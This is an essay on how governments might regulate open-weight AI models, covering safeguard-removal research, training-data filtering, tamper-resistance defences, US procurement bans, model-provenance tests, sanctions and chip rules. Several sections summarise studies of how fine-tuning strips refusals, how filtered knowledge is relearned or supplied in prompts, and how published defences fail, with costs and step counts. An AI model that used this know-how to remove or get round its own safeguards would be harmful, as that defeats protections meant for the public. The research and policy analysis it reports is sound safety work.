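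Five of the 21 models had defences designed to make safeguards harder to remove. One defence lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the defended model scored only about 18% on the knowledge test before any attack, against 45% for the ordinary version. Training on harmless material also weakened refusals. A firm like the one in Berlin could therefore damage a model's safeguards while training it to sort job applications, and would not know unless it tested the model again.

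Most people who want a model without refusals don't have to remove the safeguards themselves, because one skilled person can do it and thousands of others can download the result. Petropoulos and colleagues report that Hugging Face already offers thousands of "uncensored" versions of advanced open-weight models.

Refusals can still be worth requiring. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) argues, using a theoretical model, that removable safeguards can deter opportunistic users with little skill. They are worthwhile if the misuse they prevent outweighs the trouble they cause legitimate users, such as security staff whose questions the AI refuses to answer. The argument doesn't establish how often that is true, and the availability of uncensored versions weakens the deterrent. But a bank that installs the original AI model gets its refusals by default and has no obvious reason to remove them.

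### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A refusal hides knowledge that the model still has, but developers can instead try to keep the model from learning it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They trained some models on the full data. For others, they removed documents containing several terms associated with biological threats, which made up about 8% of the total under the stricter filter. A version of the filtering that added a second program to check the flagged documents used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

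The filtered models did about as well as the others on general tests but much worse on questions about biological threats. When they had to judge each answer separately, without seeing the alternatives, they did no better than chance. When the researchers then tried to teach them the missing material, the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Safeguards that developers add after training had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

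That is a large improvement, but still not a large obstacle in absolute terms. The additional text was about 1/1,800 the size of the original training data, and the attacks took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, which would cost $85 at an assumed $2.50 per chip per hour. O'Brien and colleagues think finding suitable text would be harder. The research dataset and tests they borrowed had cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. But if one well-funded group did the work and published the retrained model, everyone else could skip that expense.

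The protection failed when the missing information was in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well with the relevant abstract in the prompt. An additional safeguard that disrupts a model's handling of dangerous subjects blocked these answers, but no combination of defences withstood both retraining and supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the right paper may not need the model much. But many products connect a model to a search engine or a document store, and the company that builds the product chooses whether to do so.

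The experiment used multiple-choice questions as a harmless substitute for dangerous skills, and the models were weak by current standards. Casper and colleagues report that filtering works for whole areas of science but not for tendencies such as toxic language, and that one version of it was ineffective in gpt-oss. They consider it an open question whether filtering works for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. British and American testers were most worried by Kimi K3's hacking ability, so filtering may help least with the most pressing current danger.

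### The newest results

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases from training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. Removing whole documents lowered that equivalent only to about one-thirtieth. Teaching the filtered model medicine again took 13 times as many tokens as undoing "unlearning", a technique that tries to erase knowledge after training.

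Both filtering methods worked better on larger models, which is encouraging for a regulator concerned with the largest ones. But Kimi K3 has more than 1,500 times as many parameters as the biggest model in the experiment, so the trend may not hold at that size.

In October 2026, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues) challenged the *Deep Ignorance* result using the same models. The researchers made a change to the filtered model that took little compute and left its answers the same but altered how quickly it learned. The table shows its accuracy on biological-threat questions after brief retraining.

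| Model | Questions used in retraining | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, after the change | 69.3% | 54.0% |

The change removed the filtered model's disadvantage on the questions it had practised, and a similar change made the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one. Slow relearning therefore does not prove that missing knowledge is protecting a model. Rosati and colleagues go further and suggest that filtering may add little or no resistance after accounting for such changes. Their results do not fully support this, because the filtered model stayed six points behind on new questions, although that gap could be chance with only three runs per model. They also retrained for only 293 steps, compared with 10,000 in the original experiment. They accept that filtering can be useful, and they argue mathematically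 that missing information alone cannot guarantee slow relearning.

Other researchers are trying to make refusals more durable. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, a method that repeatedly simulates an attack during safety training and teaches the model to stay safe despite it. In the main experiment, on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, attacks using one set of harmful examples succeeded on 18% of test requests after PATCHER, compared with 56% after ordinary safety training. With a different set, the figures were 71% and 76%. The protection therefore depends heavily on which examples an attacker uses, and the paper's headline reductions of 53% to 68% come from the first set only.

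Independent tests may well lower these figures further. According to Casper and colleagues, the inventors of such defences often report that they resist thousands of training examples or more, but outside testers have usually broken them within several hundred steps.

### What a law can ask of the developer

If a law required models to resist modification, nobody could yet certify that a model complied. De Gregorio considers a duty to prevent modification technically infeasible once the weights are public. A regulator can more realistically require specific steps before release, such as filtering the training data, testing deliberately altered versions and documenting both. Inspectors could check whether the developer had taken these steps. The AI Act already takes a similar approach by requiring developers to evaluate and document the most capable models.

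A filtering rule has to take effect before training, not just before release. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer may not discover that its filter was ineffective until the end of a long training run, and may then have to start again. A regulator that first sees the finished model would be asking for a second training run, which would cost far more than a better filter at the start. If developers weigh the cost of complying against what a market earns them, one that earns little in Europe might accept the early request and refuse the late one.

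Rules about supervising an open-weight model must apply to whoever runs it, not to its developer. A hospital or an inference host can keep logs, report incidents, install corrected versions and shut the system down, whether or not the developer still exists. For a private copy on a laptop, these duties would fall on the user, who may be the person the law is meant to restrain.

Closed models' safeguards fail too, which weakens the case for treating open weights differently. Rathi and Radford note that jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round safeguards, take little effort and defeat even the filters companies place around hosted models. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed a closed model's safety training through its operator's fine-tuning service. An open-weight model that was never trained on dangerous material about a particular subject could even be safer on that subject than a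 hosted model that was trained on it and usually refuses to provide it.

Toh and Jain reply that a closed model's operator can detect such an attack, cancel the account and repair the safeguard. This advantage depends on the operator watching for attacks, and it cannot undo harm that has already happened. An inference host can also cancel accounts, but a banned customer can run the same open-weight model on another host.

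## Rules aimed at buyers, hosts and users instead of developers

Congress can't tell Moonshot how to filter its training data, because Moonshot is a Beijing company subject to Chinese law. American officials have therefore turned to people and companies they can regulate, such as federal employees, government contractors, companies that run Chinese models and firms that rent out chips. Most of their proposals were not yet law in early December 2026.

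| Measure | Who would have to act | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1532 of the 2026 defence act | The Pentagon | In force |
| Senator Hawley's import ban (S. 321) | Anyone bringing Chinese AI into the country | Introduced in January 2025, not passed |
| China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670) | Federal agencies and their software suppliers | Introduced in October 2026, not passed |
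| Section 1651 of the Senate's 2027 defence bill | The Pentagon and its suppliers | In the committee's text, not enacted |
| Entity List, the Commerce Department's export blacklist | American exporters | Threatened over the copying of American models, with no action by mid-November |
| Disclosure of Chinese models | Companies that use them | Under discussion |
| Licences for remote use of chips | Chip exporters and data-centre operators | In force since 19 November 2026 |

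### What the government buys

In early 2025 Texas, Australia and several other governments barred DeepSeek from their employees' work devices. An employer can enforce such a ban easily because it owns and controls the devices. But a ban on an app does not stop a department from buying other software that uses the same model.

In December 2025, Congress passed a broader rule that bars the Pentagon from using AI developed by DeepSeek or by High Flyer, the Chinese investment firm behind it. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists the rule among the year's AI provisions. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, describes the section as applying mainly to government.

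A definition that depends on who developed the AI can be disputed when one company modifies another's model. Perplexity, an American search company, retrained DeepSeek's R1 in February 2025 to remove Chinese censorship and published the result as R1 1776. Perplexity could plausibly call R1 1776 its own model, although nearly everything in it came from DeepSeek.

Other lawmakers want to cover the whole federal government. SecurityWeek's *Bipartisan Bill Aims to Block Chinese AI From Federal Agencies* described one attempt in June 2025, which made exceptions for research and counterterrorism. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced another, the China FIREWALL Act, in October 2026. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), it would forbid agencies to use or buy models from "foreign entities of concern" and require them to remove any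 they already have. It would also stop agencies from buying software that relies on such a model, so an American company could lose its federal customers by using one in its product.

Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill applies only to the Pentagon but names ten Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu and Tencent. It also covers "derivative models", which Zhou describes as models substantially derived from a restricted one through fine-tuning, distillation (training a model on another model's outputs), compression or merging. R1 1776 would clearly fall under this clause.

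The Senate Armed Services Committee reported the bill, *Senate Bill 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026), on 15 June. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version, but the Senate version was still the committee's text (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Congress had not finished the defence bill by early December, so the clause could still change or be dropped.

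Purchasing rules give Washington leverage over companies that value federal contracts. A software firm that uses a Chinese model and sells to both the Pentagon and private customers could keep two versions of its product, but replacing the model for everyone may be cheaper. Zhou expects some contractors and regulated businesses to reduce their use of Chinese models for this reason. A restaurant chain that sells nothing to the government doesn't have this incentive.

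The government has also had trouble with its own buying. In September 2026, Reuters reported that a federal website used an Alibaba model to help visitors search proposed regulations, even though the FBI had accused Alibaba of copying Anthropic's technology.

### Proving where a model came from

A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China compares Chinese models with the Huawei equipment that Congress spent $5 billion to remove from American telephone networks. The committees think models are harder to deal with, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product that does not disclose its origin. An inspector can find a Huawei radio on a mast, but the Pentagon would need a way to recognise a renamed model to enforce the derivative clause.

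The easiest evidence of a model's origin to check is in the files that come with the weights. They list the number and size of the model's layers and include its tokeniser, which contains the fixed vocabulary of text fragments that the model reads and writes. A renamed copy of Qwen normally keeps Qwen's vocabulary of about 152,000 entries. An inspector can use a match to choose which original to compare, but it does not prove that the weights are the same, because a developer can train a new model with an existing tokeniser.

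If the supplier hands over the weights, statistical tests can settle most cases. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues developed one in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025). Training starts from random numbers, so in two unrelated models there is no reason for the seventeenth neuron of one to resemble the seventeenth neuron of the other. The researchers measure how closely the corresponding parts of two models match. They then shuffle one model's neurons in a way that leaves its answers unchanged, and measure again. If they shuffle T times and k of the shuffled versions match at least as well as the original, the probability of so close a match between unrelated models is at most

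p = (k + 1) / (T + 1)

If none of 99 shuffles matches as well, p is 0.01. The researchers compared all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair.

A supplier could hide a model's origin from this test by shuffling its neurons before the inspection, which would not affect the product. The researchers designed a second test that first matches the neurons of the two models by comparing their activity. It detected that Meta had made the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 by cutting down a larger Llama model. But it does not give an exact probability of error, which might matter to a contractor accused of fraud.

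Inspectors who can only query a hosted product can do less. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena gave pairs of models the same prompts and counted how often both chose the same next word or word fragment. They treated a pair as related if it agreed significantly more often than unrelated models did. Across two collections totalling more than 600 models, 90% to 95% of the models they flagged were derivatives, and they found 80% to 90% of all derivatives.

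Those rates would be high enough to help choose which suppliers to investigate but too low to prove that any one of them broke the rules. If the Pentagon screened 1,000 products and 100 ran on restricted models, a test that caught 85% of the 100 and was right about 93% of the products it flagged would miss 15 and wrongly flag about six. If only ten ran on restricted models, the same test would catch eight or nine and still wrongly flag about seven. The models in the study also had no more than 4 billion parameters, and a real product adds instructions, filters and search results that could hide the similarity.

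Distillation is much harder to prove because the new model need not contain any of the old one's weights. DeepSeek published a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama that it had trained on R1's outputs. Comparing weights would correctly identify this model as a Llama, an American model, yet the derivative clause appears to cover it. When a company distils a hosted model, the operator may have account records, but anyone who has downloaded Qwen can generate millions of answers on their own computers, and Alibaba will have no record of it.

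The clause also needs a threshold for "substantially". An American model merged with a small share of Qwen's weights, or trained on a thousand Qwen answers among millions from other sources, is in some sense derived from Qwen. A fixed number, like the European Commission's one-third test for modified models, would be easier for suppliers to apply, but it would miss lightly modified models unless the rule treated them as copies of the original.

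The Pentagon would probably rely on suppliers' own statements. A contractor that knowingly makes a false claim for government money can owe three times the government's losses under the False Claims Act, and an employee who reports it can receive a share. A large contractor therefore has a strong reason to tell the truth about the models it chose itself, but it may know less about a component from a small supplier that started with someone else's fine-tuned model. The Senate bill would separately require AI contractors to report on their security. Contractors that use another company's model would have to get the required information from that company, so one using Qwen would have to ask Alibaba.

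### Import bans, blacklists and sanctions

Senator Josh Hawley proposed a far broader ban in January 2025, nine days after the release of R1. His Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act would prohibit the import of any AI technology or intellectual property developed in China, starting 180 days after it became law. It would also restrict American investment, counting interests in a Chinese company held "through any chain of ownership". 404 Media pointed out at the time that someone who downloaded DeepSeek could go to prison if the bill became law.

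Hawley's bill treats a download as an import, which American trade law does not always do. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that the US trade commission's power over imported "articles" did not extend to digital files sent over the internet. Congress can write a law that covers files, but customs officers can't inspect downloads at a port. The government would have to find violations through hosts, employers or searches of people's devices. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

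The Entity List mainly restricts what Americans may send to a listed company, not whether they may use its products. ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* explains that a listing affects exports and transfers of goods and technology under US export controls. Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, has been on the list since January 2025. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that NIST called Zhipu's newest model the most capable open-weight model for hacking. The listing may have made chips harder for Zhipu to get, but it has not stopped Zhipu from releasing its GLM models or American companies from using them, as the Menlo survey found.

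Since Kimi K3 appeared, officials have discussed adding other developers to the Entity List. On 22 July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model on an industrial scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the same day that Entity List designations and sanctions would be "on the table" for such conduct. Moonshot had already denied distilling American models, and several researchers told CNN that the time between Fable 5's release and K3's completion looked too short for copying on that scale. In April, Bloomberg's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026) had described a bill that would direct the government to identify offenders and consider both sanctions and Entity List designations.

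Sanctions could affect American users more directly than an Entity List designation, because they can forbid Americans to deal with a company. But a person who downloads a model under the MIT licence pays the developer nothing and signs nothing, so it is unclear whether the download counts as dealing with the company. The 1977 law behind most US sanctions exempts "informational materials", and judges relied partly on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. No court has decided whether model weights qualify. In the Tornado Cash case, an appeals court ruled that unchangeable code was not property that the Treasury could sanction, because nobody could exclude others from using it. Moonshot could make a similar argument about weights it can no longer take back, although it still owns whatever rights the licence is based on.

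Moonshot's licence could make sanctions more effective. ComplexDiscovery reports that Kimi K3 has a custom licence that requires companies with high revenue from selling access to the model to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. If the Treasury sanctioned Moonshot, a large American host could no longer make or honour such an agreement, so it would have to drop the model or breach the licence. Washington gains this leverage when a Chinese developer starts charging American companies, but not when the developer gives its model away under the MIT licence, which requires no separate agreement.

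### The dispute after Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and published its weights on 27 July. In between, on 22 July, nearly 200 American startups organised as the Little Tech Association asked President Trump not to cut off access to Chinese open-weight models. They argued that a ban would raise small companies' costs and entrench a few American suppliers.

Two days later, a group of larger companies published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and did not mention China. The signatories wanted the government to give startups and researchers more access to computing power, and to address unlawful copying through targeted laws instead of broad limits on distillation. They accepted that developers cannot control weights after publishing them and that "modified versions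 are difficult to trace or reverse", which fairly summarizes the problem with section 1651.

The letter first had 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face. OpenAI and Google soon signed, and by 28 July it had 77. ComplexDiscovery noted then that Amazon and Anthropic had not signed. Amazon appears in a later version with more than 200 names, but Anthropic does not.

Many signatories would lose money under a ban. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Fireworks and Together AI host the models. DoorDash and SpaceX had a more specific interest. The House committees had asked DoorDash about its use of Kimi, and SpaceX bought the maker of Cursor, whose Composer 2 model was built from a version of Kimi. These interests don't make the signatories' arguments wrong, but the number of signatures is better evidence of how much opposition a ban would face than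 of how safe open weights are.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and agreed that open weights increase competition and customers' control. He disagreed that openness reliably helps defenders more than attackers. He proposed stricter controls on advanced chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The chip controls and the action against distillation would benefit Anthropic commercially by slowing its Chinese rivals, while the safety tests would apply to Anthropic too.

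The United States already had a voluntary review for the most capable models. An executive order of 2 June invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before release, and it expressly rules out mandatory licensing. The review excludes open-weight models, which MacCarthy wants to change. The exclusion is hard to justify on safety grounds, because a review before release matters most when the developer can't correct the model afterwards. But including open-weight models would probably have made little difference to Kimi K3, because Moonshot had no obligation to take part.

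The US government has more control over a hosted model than over one that anyone can download. The Commerce Department's order of 12 June led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide, and the department could later reverse its decision just as completely. The government had no comparable option for Kimi K3 after 27 July, when the model's files, about 1.56 terabytes, became available on Hugging Face.

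### Making companies say what they use

In November 2026 officials were discussing a milder measure that would require companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. The Treasury and the White House science office had discussed the plan, but it was unclear whether it had much support or would become a formal rule. Officials hoped publicity would discourage companies from using the models, and so avoid a ban that might anger industry or Beijing.

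Airbnb's response suggests that the plan could influence well-known brands. The company uses Qwen in its customer service agent. When Reuters asked about this, Airbnb stressed that most of its AI activity ran on American models and that it used Chinese ones only through approved American providers. A company already this careful about describing its suppliers might well switch models to avoid a notice on its website. A little-known software firm that sells to other businesses would have less reason to worry about one.

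Disclosure would also give the government information it now lacks. The House Homeland Security Committee found that much American use of Chinese models was hard to track. But companies can disclose only what they know. If Airbnb bought a translation tool from a supplier that had fine-tuned Qwen, Airbnb's notice would be incomplete unless the supplier told Airbnb about the model. A disclosure rule would therefore need to cover suppliers too, and it would face the same problems of proof as the derivative clause.

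A notice that a model is Chinese also doesn't tell customers much about risk. The American companies that host the model for Airbnb keep the data away from Alibaba, so the main privacy objection to DeepSeek's app does not apply. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the Select Committee on China, replies that some risks remain even when companies run the models on their own computers. The committees' report mentions behaviour that ordinary evaluations may miss. A more useful notice would state which version the company runs, who hosts it and what tests it has passed, but the reported plan did not include those details.

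Buyers would find all these rules easier to accept if they had a good American alternative, because honest companies could then comply at lower cost. The House Homeland Security Committee concluded that the United States had no competitive open-weight model at the price and performance companies wanted. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports on a bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Reflection AI, an American startup, released its first open model, Beam, in October. It has 501 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion at a time, which keeps running costs down.

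These rules do nothing to restrain attackers. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, the attacker used a Chinese open-source security testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A purchasing ban would not have stopped the attack, because criminals don't depend on federal contracts, and neither would a notice on a website.

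### Slowing the next model

American officials can't recall weights that are already public, but they can make the next model harder to build. Overseas data centres had let Chinese laboratories use Nvidia chips without importing them. In June 2026 Moolenaar and Gottheimer backed a bill against this practice that would help cloud companies detect and report misuse, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole in Advanced AI Chip* (2026). The Commerce Department then changed its export rules. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026) explains that exporters now need licences for advanced chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

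This rule reaches the developer indirectly, through the companies that own the machines it rents. It could matter a great deal to Moonshot. Unnamed sources told The Business Times in November that the company expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost access to these machines entirely. The rule is only weeks old, so that expectation is still untested. The rule does not affect the availability of models Moonshot has already published.

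American laboratories have also tried to stop competitors from distilling their models, which means training other models on their answers. Zhou reports that Anthropic introduced defences against distillation in October 2026. It stopped users from editing past conversations, limited suspicious accounts and charged for some malicious requests. Anthropic says that these measures cut the reasoning text copiers could extract by 90% to 99%, and that it banned tens of thousands of accounts. It can do this because it hosts its models. It also warned that copiers would move to less protected services if other companies did not adopt similar defences.

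### What Beijing licenses and what it might withhold

China mainly regulates AI services offered to the public. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer such services to people in mainland China. They exclude organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. A factory in Shenzhen can therefore run Meta's Llama for its own engineers without registering it under these rules, although it remains subject to Chinese laws on data, security and content.

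In China, a company must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before launching a public chatbot that could influence public opinion, which amounts to needing a licence. Officials had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025. Under a technical standard from February 2024, a chatbot should refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden test questions and no more than 5% of acceptable ones. Companies should also build only on registered foundation models. Under that rule, a Chinese company could download Llama but not sell the public a chatbot based on it.

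Foreign companies have adjusted to China's rules. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, said in February 2025 that Apple would use Alibaba's AI in iPhones sold in China. Apple values the Chinese market too much to ignore the rules, so regulation that relies on market access works there as usual. The Interim Measures also let Chinese officials have foreign services blocked when they break the rules, a tool that Italy's Garante did not use against DeepSeek.

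These domestic rules may also have affected weights that people download abroad. Chinese developers train their models to pass political tests at home, and it is cheaper to publish the same model abroad than to train another. The political narratives that American evaluators found in DeepSeek's models fit this explanation, although some of them could come from the training data. If so, Chinese law has changed the models that developers release worldwide, while European law has so far mostly changed their documents. But others can remove the change with further training, as Perplexity did with R1 1776.

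Beijing may go further and stop some releases. It has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. It could do so through its catalogue of restricted technology exports. In August 2020, while Washington was pressing for the sale of TikTok, Beijing added recommendation algorithms to that catalogue, which gave it a veto over any deal that included TikTok's algorithm.

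If Beijing restricted the export of open-weight models, Chinese developers would almost certainly obey, as Netscape obeyed American export law in the 1990s. American companies that depend on Kimi or Qwen could keep the versions they had already downloaded but would stop getting better ones, and a model a year out of date is a serious handicap in software development. The restriction would also contradict the State Council's stated aim of building an open-source ecosystem with "international influence". Beijing would have to decide whether it gained more from foreigners' dependence on Chinese models or from keeping the best ones at home.

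### Britain's possession offence

Britain has made it a crime to possess, make, adapt or supply an image generator built or adapted to produce child sexual abuse images. The offence carries a maximum sentence of five years in prison and originated in the Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in February 2025. Unlike the American TAKE IT DOWN Act, it applies even if no one has published an image.

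Most of the rules above have little effect once a file is on a private computer, but a possession offence applies to the person who has it there, wherever the developer is located and even if the hub has deleted the original. Someone who obtained a prohibited model before the offence took effect could commit it by keeping the file. The police still have to find the file, and although they can look for it when they search devices in other investigations, an altered file with a meaningless name is easy to overlook.

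The offence is workable because it is narrow. A general image generator such as SDXL does not qualify merely because someone could misuse it, but a LoRA trained to produce abuse images does. The case is less clear when an owner has combined suspicious add-ons or instructions with a model that has many lawful uses, and prosecutors would need evidence of what the owner had adapted it to do. Testing a file can produce illegal images, so in November 2025 the government proposed a power to authorise AI developers and child protection groups to carry out such tests.

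Hawley's bill comes close to extending this approach to all Chinese models. The police can treat possession of a model built to produce child abuse images as evidence of wrongdoing because almost nobody has a legitimate reason to keep one. But students, programmers and large companies keep Qwen, a Chinese model, on their computers for ordinary work. Prosecutors would have to ignore most of these users or punish people who had done no harm, and neither would help them find the few who were using the same files to break into banks.
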